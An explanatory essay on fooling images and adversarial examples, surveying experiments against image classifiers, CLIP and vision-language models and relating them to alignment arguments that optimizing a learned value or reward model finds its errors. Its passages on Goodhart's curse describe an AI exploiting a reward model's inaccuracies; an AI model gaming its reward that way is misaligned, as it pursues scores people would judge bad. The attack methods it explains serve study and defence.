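# Fooling images and adversarial inputs as evidence about learned concepts under optimization

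## What it means for a learned concept to fail under optimization

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to a category, such as "starfish" or "school bus". The best ones are neural networks, which perform many steps of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, are learned from labelled photographs rather than set by a programmer. These networks classify ordinary photographs well, but it is easy to make pictures that they get badly wrong. A fooling image looks like noise or an abstract pattern to people, but the network assigns it to a category with near-certainty. An adversarial example is a photograph changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to change the network's answer.

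Some writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, apply such pictures to a future AI that might rely on a learned model of which outcomes are good. If that model resembles an image classifier, they argue, it could score every ordinary outcome correctly and still give its highest score to a terrible one. Whether the pictures support that conclusion depends on details of how a classifier works.

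### From pixels to confidence

To a computer, a picture is a list of numbers. A colour photograph 800 pixels wide and 600 high is 1.44 million numbers, each between 0 and 255. A classifier combines these into one raw score, called a logit, for each category. The simplest method is a weighted sum. The slides for *Image Classification* (2025), a lecture in Stanford's computer vision course CS231n, give an example with four pixels, whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and adding a constant of 1.1 to the weighted sum gives a cat logit of −96.8. The dog logit, which uses different weights, is 437.9, so this classifier would label the picture a dog, though its weights are only illustrative. A deep network has many layers of such sums, with a simple non-linear step between them, but it also produces one logit per category.

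The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities. It raises the number *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

P(c) = exp(S_c) / Σ exp(S_k)

Here S_c is the logit of category c, and the sum runs over all the categories. Exponentiating logits of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7 gives 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 13%, 87% and almost zero. Each probability is the classifier's confidence in that category. The probabilities always add up to 100%, so the classifier can't output "none of these" unless its designers add such a category. They also depend only on the gaps between logits. With two categories, a confidence of 99.99% means that one logit exceeds the other by about 9.2, and a picture can produce a large gap without looking much like anything.

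During training, the loss measures how wrong the network was. If the right answer for a picture was "cat" and the network gave it a probability of 13%, the loss is −log(0.13), or 2.04. The gradient of the loss, found with calculus, is how much the loss would change for each weight if that weight rose a little. Training shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many pictures.

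The 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains that one can hold the weights fixed and take the gradient with respect to the pixels instead of the weights. This gradient shows which pixels to brighten or darken to raise or lower a score. In the four-pixel example, the gradient of the cat logit is the row of cat weights. Brightening the fourth pixel raises the logit most, and darkening the second also raises it.

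In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) optimized images against a network they had trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They started from a blank image and used gradient ascent to increase one category's logit minus a penalty on large pixel values. The resulting pictures were understandable and showed several aspects of a category's appearance at once. They chose the logit over the confidence because a search can also raise confidence by lowering the other categories' logits. When they tried confidence, the pictures were less clear.

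The toy classifier shows the difference between a high cat logit and high confidence in "cat". Each of its four pixels can take any value from 0 to 255. The picture with values 255, 0, 255 and 255 has the highest possible cat logit, 587.6, but its dog logit is 921.2, so the confidence in "cat" is practically zero. The picture with values 0, 0, 0 and 255, which is three black pixels and a white one, has a lower cat logit, 511.1, but its dog logit is only 3.2, so the confidence in "cat" is practically 100%.

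### The human concept and the learned concept

Some notation helps here. Let V be the human concept: V(x) is how well people would judge the input x to fit a category, for instance the share of viewers who would call a picture a starfish. Let V̂ be the learned concept, the score that the trained network computes for the same input. Depending on the experiment, that score may be a logit or a confidence. A search that optimizes for the learned concept looks for the input

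x* = argmax V̂(x),

that is, the x with the highest score among all those that the search may consider. In practice a search rarely reaches the true maximum, and x* stands for the best that it found.

The learned concept fails under optimization when V̂(x*) is high and V(x*) is low. This is a stricter condition than concept divergence, which is any disagreement between V and V̂ away from natural data. A network could mislabel billions of strange images without failing in this sense, as long as the images it scored highest were good pictures of starfish.

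A good test result doesn't rule this out, because developers measure accuracy on photographs that they held back from training but took from the same source. The result only estimates how often V̂ and V agree on inputs of that kind. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, has 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and each number has 256 possible values, so the number of possible pictures is 256 to the power 3,072, which has about 7,400 digits. A network could return nonsense on nearly all of them with no loss of test accuracy, so the test can't show whether any network does.

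In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied a common kind of network, built from units that pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, so the gap between logits keeps growing along almost any straight line that leads far enough from the training data, and the softmax turns that gap into confidence near 100%. Images can't lie arbitrarily far from the training data because pixel values stop at 255, and Hein and colleagues found that a special form of training holds confidence down surprisingly well for images. Ordinary training does not penalize high confidence on inputs unlike the training data.

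A test can also miss errors on exactly the kind of inputs it samples. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, who trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres with radii 1 and 1.3. After a million training points, the network made no mistakes on 10 million random samples. But the boundary it had learned was an ellipsoid, and most of the ellipsoid's axes had the wrong length, some ending inside the inner sphere and others outside the outer one. The network therefore had to misclassify some points on the spheres. Random sampling had missed these points, but a search that follows the gradient could find them.

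### A small budget, or every possible image

Much depends on which inputs the search may consider. In the most common kind of experiment, the search starts from a natural photograph and may move only a short distance from it, up to a limit called the perturbation budget ε. If nobody can see the change, V has not changed, so any large movement in V̂ is an error. In the toy example, a budget of 10 brightness levels per pixel lets a search cut the dog logit's lead over the cat logit by 71 out of 534.7, which is too little to change the answer. But a real photograph has over a million numbers to adjust, and the small effects of adjusting each one add up.

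A search over all images has no such anchor. It may start from a blank picture or from noise and end at any image, so a person has to look at the result and say what it is. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used this kind of search in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* to produce unrecognizable images that networks labelled with 99.99% confidence.

The wide search is the closer analogy for the argument about values, because an AI that steers toward high-scoring outcomes has no reason to stay within an imperceptible distance of a familiar one. The small budget is hard to justify even in ordinary computer security. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) reports looking for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes indistinguishable, and finding no compelling case. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) drops the restriction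 for the same reason when it discusses AI systems that optimize against one another. The literature less often mentions that the wide search can also be too wide. A real AI chooses among the outcomes it can bring about, which are far fewer than all the outcomes one could describe.

### The optimizer's curse

Part of the problem can arise without neural networks. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) considered a decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and chooses the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are unbiased, the estimate for the chosen option will be too high on average, because overestimating an option makes it more likely to be chosen.

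A simple case shows the size of the effect. Suppose every option has a true value of 0, and each score is that value plus an error from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The winning score is then entirely error. It averages 0 with one option, and the lookup table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives averages of 1.54 with 10 options and 2.51 with 100. For 1,000 options, a formula from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives 3.24.

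The figure grows slowly with the number of options, and even ten billion options raise it only to about 6.4. Searching also doesn't leave the chooser in this example worse off, because the chooser expects 3.24 and gets 0, but would have got 0 without searching.

The inflation shrinks further when the options' true values differ. In Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which replaces some faulty figures in the original paper, the winner's score is inflated by 0.85 standard deviations of the error when three options are equally good. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the inflation falls to 0.54 and the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the inflation is 0.07 and the choice is right 98% of the time.

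Or suppose the true values of 1,000 options vary as much as the errors do, with both following the standard normal distribution. The winner will score about 4.6, of which half is error. Its true value of about 2.3 still beats roughly 99 options in 100, so the chooser gets a very good option, though one worth less than its score. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article that applies the idea to AI alignment, also concedes that picking the highest measure remains the best strategy when the measure and the true value follow a joint normal distribution and rise together.

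So the curse by itself only makes the winner overrated. Bad winners come from uneven errors, as another example in the article shows. Five actions are each worth $10, and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of $2. Five others are each worth −$20, and their errors have a standard deviation of $100. One of the bad actions will have the highest of the ten estimates about nine times in ten, because picking the highest estimate here favors the actions whose values are estimated least accurately.

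Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, coined the name "Goodhart's curse" for what happens when this effect applies to a learned measure of value. It combines the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In the notation used here, V̂(x) equals V(x) plus an error, so a search for high V̂ selects for both high V and high error. This also holds for searches that don't list their options one by one, such as gradient ascent, which can raise the error as well as V. A network's errors form slopes that a gradient can follow, unlike the independent draws in the table of normal maxima, so the table's slow growth doesn't show how fast gradient ascent will find them.

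Smith and Winkler's proposed remedy is to start from prior beliefs about how good the options are likely to be and how noisy the estimates are, and mark down high estimates accordingly. This works if the prior beliefs are right, but according to *Goodhart's Curse*, a sufficiently wide search would find the places where they are wrong. *Goodhart's Curse* doesn't estimate how large the remaining flaws would be, and it acknowledges that nobody has yet set out convincingly the exact conditions under which the curse applies. The arithmetic doesn't settle whether a trained network's errors are like the mild noise of the 1,000 options or like the five actions with the $100 error. Experiments on images are one of the few sources of evidence on that question.

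### From images to values

The inference from image classifiers to values needs four premises:

1. A learned concept can match the human one on natural data and diverge from it elsewhere.
2. Optimizing for the learned concept's score finds the divergence.
3. A learned concept of value would resemble image concepts in this respect.
4. An AI guided by such a concept would search in this way.

If all four premises hold, the AI would aim at an outcome that scores extremely high on its learned concept of value but that people would judge to be bad. Premises 1 and 2 are about existing networks, and anyone with a classifier can test them. Premise 3 is an analogy, and a weak one if the failures on images are caused by something specific to pixels. Premise 4 is about how an AI makes decisions, and fooling images provide no direct evidence about that.

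People do make this argument, though they seldom state every step. In April 2026 David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal and founder of a non-profit that warns the public about AI, published "Reasons not to trust AI" on the forum LessWrong. Krueger wrote that AI systems seem to have "alien concepts", and treated their vulnerability to adversarial inputs as a primary piece of evidence for this. Krueger added that the problem arises even where a system otherwise seems to grasp the concept well, which is premise 1. Krueger concluded that a person who passes the bar exam probably has the other abilities a lawyer needs, but that passing is much weaker evidence of those abilities in an AI. The post was one of a month of daily pieces, most of which took an hour or two according to Krueger's *Reflections on InkHaven*, and in it Krueger asserts the link between adversarial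 inputs and alien concepts more than he defends it.

One reader questioned that link, suggesting that these failures might come from differences in how people and networks process sensory input rather than from a difference in concepts. If so, they might be fixable and less likely to lead to misbehaviour in the long run. Krueger called this a good point and knew of no research that framed the question that way. The question is central to premise 3, because a model that judges written descriptions of outcomes might not share a fault in how networks process pixels.

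*Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues that a function that is right about actions almost all the time on natural inputs "isn't safe if you use it to drive an ..." for unnatural ones. The essay quotes a 2018 prediction by Yudkowsky that functions learned by gradient descent would keep such flaws, but tentatively suggests that better methods may remove them.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) imagines a neural network that defines a utility function and a second agent that tries to maximize it. The agent would have an incentive to find and exploit the network's errors, much as adversarial examples do. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* infers that a fully robust model of human values should be safe to optimize. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) goes further, claiming that an AI system trained to score well on a reward model, a network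 that predicts human preferences, will "inevitably" find and exploit the model's inaccuracies. To find and correct them, it proposes repeatedly training a system against the reward model, showing people what the system does and adding their judgements to the data. The optimizer's curse alone does not justify "inevitably". It makes some inflation of the winning score close to certain, but absurd or dangerous behaviour also requires uneven errors.

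These papers assume premise 4 by positing a learned evaluator and an optimizer whose only purpose is to raise the evaluator's score. Alex Turner and Garrett Baker, who also write on alignment, object that an AI that cares about good outcomes need not be built this way, and would not want to look for inputs that fool its own values.

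## Noise and patterns that networks label with near-certainty

Researchers can use existing image classifiers to test premise 1, that a learned concept differs from the human one on inputs far from natural data, and premise 2, that a search for high scores finds those differences. Nguyen and colleagues ran the best-known test, a search over all possible images. They had hoped for recognizable pictures but mostly got noise and abstract patterns.

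### How the searches worked

The experiments used two networks. LeNet classifies the handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images, and gets 0.94% of them wrong. AlexNet sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. It was trained on 1.3 million photographs, and its top prediction is wrong for 42.6% of new ones, an error rate close to the best available a few years before the experiments.

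Most of the fooling images came from an evolutionary algorithm, a program that changes images at random and keeps the changes that raise a score. The version in these experiments, MAP-Elites, stores the best image found so far for every category. At each step it mutates a stored image and feeds the result to the network, which returns a confidence for each category. The new image replaces the stored one in every category where it scores higher. A mutated "starfish" can become the new best "baseball", so a single run improves the images for all 1,000 categories. The algorithm uses only the network's confidences, not its gradients or weights.

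How the program stores an image determines what a mutation can do. In the pixel encoding, an image is a list of pixel values that start out random. Each value starts with a 10% chance of changing in a mutation, and this chance halves every 1,000 generations. Because the values change independently, the images look like television static.

The other encoding stores each image as a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Running it on every pixel draws the picture. Its units apply simple functions, such as a sine wave or a bell curve, which give the images regular shapes, stripes and symmetries. For example, passing the horizontal coordinate through a bell curve makes the left and right halves mirror each other, and passing the vertical coordinate through a sine wave repeats a pattern from top to bottom. A mutation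 changes a weight or adds a unit, which can alter the whole picture.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried gradient ascent on the pixels to increase the network's confidence. They started from the average ImageNet photograph plus a little noise and stopped when the confidence reached 99.99%.

### The confidence they reached

Evolution produced unrecognizable images for every digit that the digit network labeled as that digit with 99.99% confidence. This took fewer than 50 generations with the pixel encoding and only a few with CPPNs.

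On ImageNet, the pixel encoding reached a median confidence of 21.59% across the 1,000 categories after 20,000 generations, though 45 categories had images at 99% or more. The CPPN encoding reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. For comparison, *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* reports that AlexNet's median confidence was 60.3% on 50,000 test photographs and 86.7% on those it classified correctly. The typical CPPN image therefore scored about as high as a correctly classified photograph.

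The low figure for the pixel encoding reflected a short search. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the experiment on AlexNet. The median was 25.9% with about 8,000 images per category, as in the original experiment, and 99.9% with 50,000. A developer who stopped at 8,000 could have concluded that AlexNet mostly resists static, so a failed search is weak evidence that a learned concept has no such flaws.

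The CPPN search had less success with cats and dogs than with other categories. ImageNet has many breeds of both, and Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. The network saw more cats and dogs in training, so it may have learned them better. Alternatively, the search may have had trouble finding a pattern that scored high for one breed but not for similar breeds, because the softmax function gives high confidence only when one class scores well above the rest. The first explanation suggests that more training data would reduce fooling, and the second suggests that finer categories would.

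Gradient ascent produced mostly unrecognizable images that the network labeled with 99.99% confidence. When Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty on large pixel values, as Simonyan and colleagues had done, the images became more recognizable and average confidence fell only to 98.6%.

### How much the patterns share with the category

CPPNs can produce images that people and AlexNet label similarly, so the search did not fail for lack of recognizable pictures to find. Nguyen and colleagues showed this with images from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred CPPN images by choosing the ones they liked as parents of the next generation. Visitors had produced and named pictures of recognizable objects, and AlexNet's top label was often related to the name.

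However, this control has a gap, because evolution with a single goal may struggle to reach good pictures whatever score the network would give them. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which this kind of search failed to recreate Picbreeder images even when those images were its explicit targets. The fooling images show that meaningless patterns can score near the maximum, but not that good pictures score lower.

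Many of the patterns also contain features of the category. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. The evolutionary algorithm often repeated such a feature across the image, and deleting some of the copies usually lowered the network's confidence a little. Photographs rarely show dozens of copies of one part of an object, so Nguyen and colleagues infer that the network had learned local features more than the overall structure of objects.

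Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people notice these features. They showed 200 people 48 of the CPPN images and asked them to guess which of two labels a machine had given each one. The wrong label came from another image in the set. People picked the machine's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human and machine classifications of such images are robustly related.

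Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed these data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and disagreed. When people chose from all 48 labels, they agreed with the network on about 10% of the images. That is well above the 2% expected from guessing, but none of the 335 participants agreed with the network on even half of the images. Much of the agreement came from a few images that looked like the category, such as a "chain-link fence".

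Dujmović and colleagues ran a new experiment with harder alternatives. For a glowing orange curve that AlexNet had labelled "volcano", people had to choose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Across ten images, people chose AlexNet's label 28.5% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They had chosen it 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random. AlexNet had been over 99% confident with all 1,000 categories available. People could see the orange curve too, but to them it fitted many categories equally well.

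For these images, the learned concept differs from the human one mostly in that a colour or texture is enough to identify an object. The two concepts diverge more completely for static. Dujmović and colleagues made noise images by gradient ascent against AlexNet and a later network, ResNet-18, and people's agreement with the labels was no better than chance for any of these images.

### Transfer to other networks

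If each network made its own random errors, an image that fooled one would rarely fool another, and averaging several networks would remove most of the problem. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with pairs of networks that shared a design and training data but started from different random weights. On average, the second ImageNet network gave 64.4% of the CPPN images the same label as the first. Both networks were at least 99% confident in that label for only 6.1% of the images. The digit networks agreed on 46.0% of images, and both were at least 99% confident on 27.3%.

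Transfer was weaker between different designs. AlexNet and another network, GoogLeNet, gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet and 17.3% of those evolved against AlexNet. Random agreement among 1,000 categories would be about 0.1%, so the networks share many of their errors, presumably because they were trained on the same photographs.

The next search optimized images for the average confidence of three networks: AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. After 4,000 generations, it had found images with an average of 90% or more for 231 of the 1,000 categories, and the median across categories was 65.2%. An average of 90% requires at least 70% from every network, so these images fooled all three. Averaging made fooling harder but didn't prevent it, although the test was limited because two of the three networks are nearly alike.

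*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) describes images optimized to reproduce the activity that a photograph causes inside a network, rather than to score highly for one category. Images that match the late layers of a single network remain unrecognizable, but matching several networks at once can produce natural-looking, recognizable ones. Matching a whole pattern of activity is a stricter requirement than a high category score, which may explain some of the difference in results.

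However, people may not agree with a label even when many networks do. Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 fooling images that at least nine of ten networks confidently gave the same label. When the other labels on offer were hard to rule out, people chose the networks' label slightly less often than they would have by guessing.

### Training on the fooling images

A developer could respond by adding fooling images to the training data under their own label. Nguyen and colleagues tried this with CPPN images. For digits, they added 6,000 fooling images as an eleventh category, trained a new network, evolved new images against it, and added some of those before training the next. The median confidence of newly evolved images dipped to 72.5% for the fourth network and 76.1% for the seventh. By the fifteenth, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set, but the median confidence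 was still 99.15%. Accuracy on real digits stayed about the same across the networks, so the problem could not be detected by measuring accuracy.

Nguyen and colleagues added a category of 9,000 fooling images to ImageNet, about seven times the number of photographs in an ordinary category, and trained a new network. After this one round of retraining, the median confidence that evolved images reached fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, while the error rate on ordinary test photographs stayed at 42.6%. Retraining had not prevented fooling when the fooling category was of normal size.

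Part of this gain came from learning to recognize CPPN images in general. When Nguyen and colleagues gave the retrained network 70 pictures from Picbreeder that people can recognize, it put 45 of them in the fooling category, so retraining had introduced a new mismatch with the human concept. Learning to recognize CPPN images also explains why digits were harder to protect, since CPPN patterns look quite unlike photographs but more like pen strokes. A network that has learned to detect images from one kind of search may have no protection against images from another.

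### Why a category covers so much more than its examples

Nguyen and colleagues explain the fooling images by what a classifier learns. A discriminative model estimates p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an image x. To do so, it divides the space of images into regions, one per category, so even an image unlike anything in the training data falls into some region. The photographs of a category may fill only a tiny part of its region. An image far from the region's borders can therefore get high confidence even when no photograph is anywhere near it.

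Bayes' rule shows how extreme this can be. Suppose that starfish and baseballs are the only two categories and are equally common. Suppose also that an orange and blue pattern has a probability density of 10⁻⁵⁰ among starfish photographs and 10⁻⁶⁰ among baseball photographs. Then

P(starfish | x) = 10⁻⁵⁰ / (10⁻⁵⁰ + 10⁻⁶⁰),

which is more than 99.99999999%. The pattern practically never occurs in a photograph of either, but if it must be one of the two, "starfish" is the right answer. Near-certainty about such an image need not even be a mistake on the question that the network learned to answer. It becomes a mistake when someone reads the confidence as a measure of how good a starfish the image is.

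A generative model also estimates p(x), how likely the image is to occur. It could discount the label of the orange and blue pattern because the pattern's p(x) is tiny. Nguyen and colleagues could not test this in 2015 because generative models did not yet work well on data as complex as ImageNet. Later findings cited by Hein and colleagues make this remedy less certain, since generative models can assign high density to inputs from outside the category they are supposed to model.

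### Confidence along a ray

The piecewise linear networks that Hein and colleagues studied, called ReLU networks, must be confident far from the training data. The short proof starts from the fact that each network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

Take almost any input x and multiply all its numbers by a factor α. As α grows, αx moves outward along a ray. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can never enter it again. Since there are only finitely many, the ray must eventually stay in a single region. From that point on, the logit of category k is

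S_k(αx) = s_k α + a_k,

where s_k and a_k are constants. The category with the largest slope s_k pulls ahead of the others, its lead grows in proportion to α, and its confidence approaches 100%. The proof assumes only that no two categories have identical weights in the region, which would hardly ever happen in a trained network.

A tiny difference in slope is enough to produce near-certainty. With two categories and a lead of 0.01α, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−0.01α)), which is 50.2% at α = 1, 73.1% at α = 100 and 99.995% at α = 1,000. The input is no more like the category at α = 1,000 than at α = 1, because only its scale has changed.

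Pixel values are capped, which limits how much the theorem explains. At α = 1,000, a mid-grey pixel of about 128 would become 128,000, so the theorem guarantees high confidence only for inputs that may lie outside the range of real images. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST and 8.1 for CIFAR-10, and most of the resulting inputs were not valid images. When they cut the excess values back to the maximum, at least 98.7% of the images still got more than 95% confidence on each of four datasets. High confidence on noise is therefore easy to find within the range of real images too, although the theorem doesn't predict this.

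The theorem also guarantees only that some category will win. It doesn't explain how a search can reach high confidence for nearly any chosen category, or why the resulting images contain stitching and buttons.

Hein and colleagues proved that a radial basis function network, whose scores depend on the distance to stored training examples, gives nearly equal probabilities to all categories for inputs far from the training data. They also trained ReLU networks to do this on noise, including noise adjusted to raise the network's confidence. On CIFAR-10, training on the adjusted noise reduced the average top confidence on such noise from 100% to 11.2%, where 10% is the lowest possible, without reducing accuracy on real pictures. Training only on unadjusted noise left that confidence at 98.5%. Neither method reduced the confidence, about 76%, on photographs from CIFAR-100, a related collection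 with other categories.

### Tests on later networks

AlexNet dates from 2012, so Gupta and colleagues repeated the searches on two later designs: ResNet-50, from 2015, and ViT-B/16, from 2020. They added a simpler search called SPOOF. It starts from a black image, sets one colour value of one random pixel to a random level, and keeps the change if the confidence in the chosen category rises. These are the median confidences that they reached:

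| Search | Images tried per category | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN encoding | 2,000 | 90.8% | 51.6% | 79.5% |
| CPPN encoding | 50,000 | 99.2% | 81.8% | 92.4% |
| Pixel encoding | 8,000 | 25.9% | 28.7% | 95.1% |
| Pixel encoding | 50,000 | 99.9% | 79.5% | 99.5% |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |

The SPOOF images are almost entirely black. Against ResNet-50, the median image has non-black pixels in 1.25% of its area, or about 630 out of 50,176. The search didn't reach high confidence for some categories, and the average confidence for ResNet-50 was 79.5%, well below the median. Against ViT-B/16 the average was 99.4%. Each accepted change builds on the earlier ones, so 50,000 tries raise confidence much more than 50,000 independent guesses would.

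The theorem of Hein and colleagues doesn't cover ViT-B/16, because transformers are not piecewise linear. Yet ViT-B/16 was the easiest of the three networks to fool with static, so the growth of logits along a ray can't be the whole explanation. Better accuracy on photographs also did not bring better resistance to static.

Gupta and colleagues also retrained the networks with a fooling category. The pixel encoding's median against ResNet-50 fell from 79.5% to 2.6%, but no other median fell by more than seven points, and SPOOF still exceeded 97% on all three networks when given three times as many tries. They conclude that retraining offers no meaningful protection. But they adjusted only each network's final layer, whereas in 2015 Nguyen and colleagues trained a whole network for about ten days. Retraining a whole network may still produce the large improvement seen on ImageNet.

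All these classifiers must divide 100% among a fixed set of categories, which might explain their confidence. CLIP, a widely used model that scores how well a caption fits an image, has no such constraint. It turns the image and the caption into vectors and measures how closely their directions match. A perfect match scores 1, but good matches typically score only about 0.3. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) used gradients to find one image that scored high for the titles of all ten famous paintings they tested. The real paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 on their own titles. The optimized image, which looks like none of them, scored about 0.54 on every title.

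This meets the strict definition of failure under optimization, because the search found an unrecognizable image that outscores the real pictures, including the "Mona Lisa" and "Guernica". Ordinary random noise scored only 0.12 to 0.18, so the high score came from the search. Freiberger and colleagues trace the weakness to a known property of CLIP. It represents images and captions as lists of numbers that lie in separate areas, so real pictures can never match their captions very closely, and an unnatural image can come closer. Reducing that separation made the attack less effective.

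The same model can also yield recognizable pictures. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) optimized images to match a caption according to CLIP. Changing the pixels directly gave noise. They then built each image as a sum of layers at every resolution from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 pixels and optimized all the layers together, while randomly shifting the image and adding noise. This gave coherent pictures of an erupting volcano and of Cambridge on a winter night, although CLIP had not been trained to generate images. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) reports the same contrast between noise at full resolution and interpretable images at many resolutions. CLIP's learned concept of a volcano evidently includes much of what people mean by the word. CLIP gives high scores to some noise as well as to recognizable volcanoes, and which of them a search finds depends on how it changes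 the image.

Vision-language models answer questions about a picture in words, so they can decline to name an object. Wang (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, gave such models, including GPT-4o, anomalous and ambiguous images. Newer and larger models did better than earlier ones, but still tended to follow the instruction to classify, giving confident answers to unclear pictures. On ordinary photographs, telling them to abstain when unsure made them almost perfectly reliable in several settings. Some of the overconfidence of older image classifiers may therefore come from having no option to abstain. However, Wang used standard tests and did not search for images that would defeat the models.

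Earle and colleagues came closer to a search by replacing Picbreeder's human visitors with vision-language models. In each session, a model received 15 CPPN images at a time, selected parents for the next generation, and published one image after 20 generations. Two thousand sessions with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced many recognizable forms, including foxes, cars and soda cans. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite drifted toward fine-grained noise, and two small open Qwen3-VL models ended up with only that kind of noise. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than 2.5 Pro, so capability was not the only factor.

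Gemini 2.5 Pro was also susceptible when Earle and colleagues gave it 1,000 different personalities to act out. Between 10% and 20% of the published images were grey, intricate patterns that people could not interpret, which the researchers liken to adversarial attacks. The comparison with the 2015 work is loose, because the models chose images by preference rather than maximizing confidence in a category, and 20 choices among 15 images is very little search pressure. Earle and colleagues also scored the variety of each collection by having a model caption every image and measuring how widely the captions differed in meaning. The collection with the uninterpretable patterns scored 0.734, the highest of any the models produced and about the same as the 0.730 for images bred by people.

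## Changes to an image too small for people to see

Nguyen and colleagues' search could end at any image, but a year earlier Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had stayed as close as possible to real pictures. They took images that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choice. They found such a change for every image and every network they tried. AlexNet labelled a random selection of altered photographs "ostrich", and over 64 examples the typical change to a pixel value was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, recalls coining the term "adversarial example" while helping to write the 2013 paper.

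The direction of the change mattered much more than its size. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about 16 times as large made the digits barely readable, but the network still got 51% of them right.

To test transfer, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Images altered to fool a network trained on the first half fooled a network of the same design trained on the second half only 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the changes to 0.1, the figure rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. The smallest change that fools one network moves the image just past that network's boundary between two labels, so it often won't fool a second network whose boundary is slightly different. A larger change in the same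 direction moves the image past both boundaries.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the errors might form tiny pockets, too rare to turn up in a test set but scattered so densely that one lies near every image. They also calculated the most that each of AlexNet's eight layers could enlarge a change. These upper limits range from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to about 790,000. A tiny change could therefore grow enormously through the network, although the limits don't show that any change actually grows that much.

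### How tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a simpler explanation, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like weighted sums of their inputs.

Suppose a classifier computes a logit as a weighted sum of the values in a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels with three colours, which makes 150,528 values. Suppose also that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Now raise each value by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, where the weight is positive, and lower it by the same amount where the weight is negative. Every change pushes the logit upward, and the total is

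150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

If the direction of each change is random instead, most of the effects cancel. The typical total then grows only with the square root of the number of values:

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015.

With two categories, raising one logit by 5.9 increases the classifier's confidence in that category from 5% to 95%, while raising it by 0.015 increases confidence only to 5.1%. Nobody could see either change to the image, and a developer who tested the classifier with random noise would conclude that it was very stable.

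In general, a budget of ε per value can move a weighted sum of n values by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift can be large mainly because an image has many values. With the same weights, a 784-pixel digit would allow a shift of only 0.03, so experiments on digits usually need larger budgets.

The gradient with respect to the pixels shows how a deep network would respond to small changes if it were a weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues used this in the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. On images of digits, ε = 0.25 makes a clearly visible change but leaves the digits easy to read. At that setting, a linear classifier got 99.9% wrong. A deep network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, ε = 0.1 gave an error rate of 87%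 and a similar confidence.

The success of a single step is evidence for the linear explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues also tracked the logits while moving a digit further in the chosen direction. The logits changed along nearly straight lines, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range, so the errors fill broad regions rather than tiny pockets. A radial basis function network, which responds only near stored examples, got 55.4% of the altered digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%.

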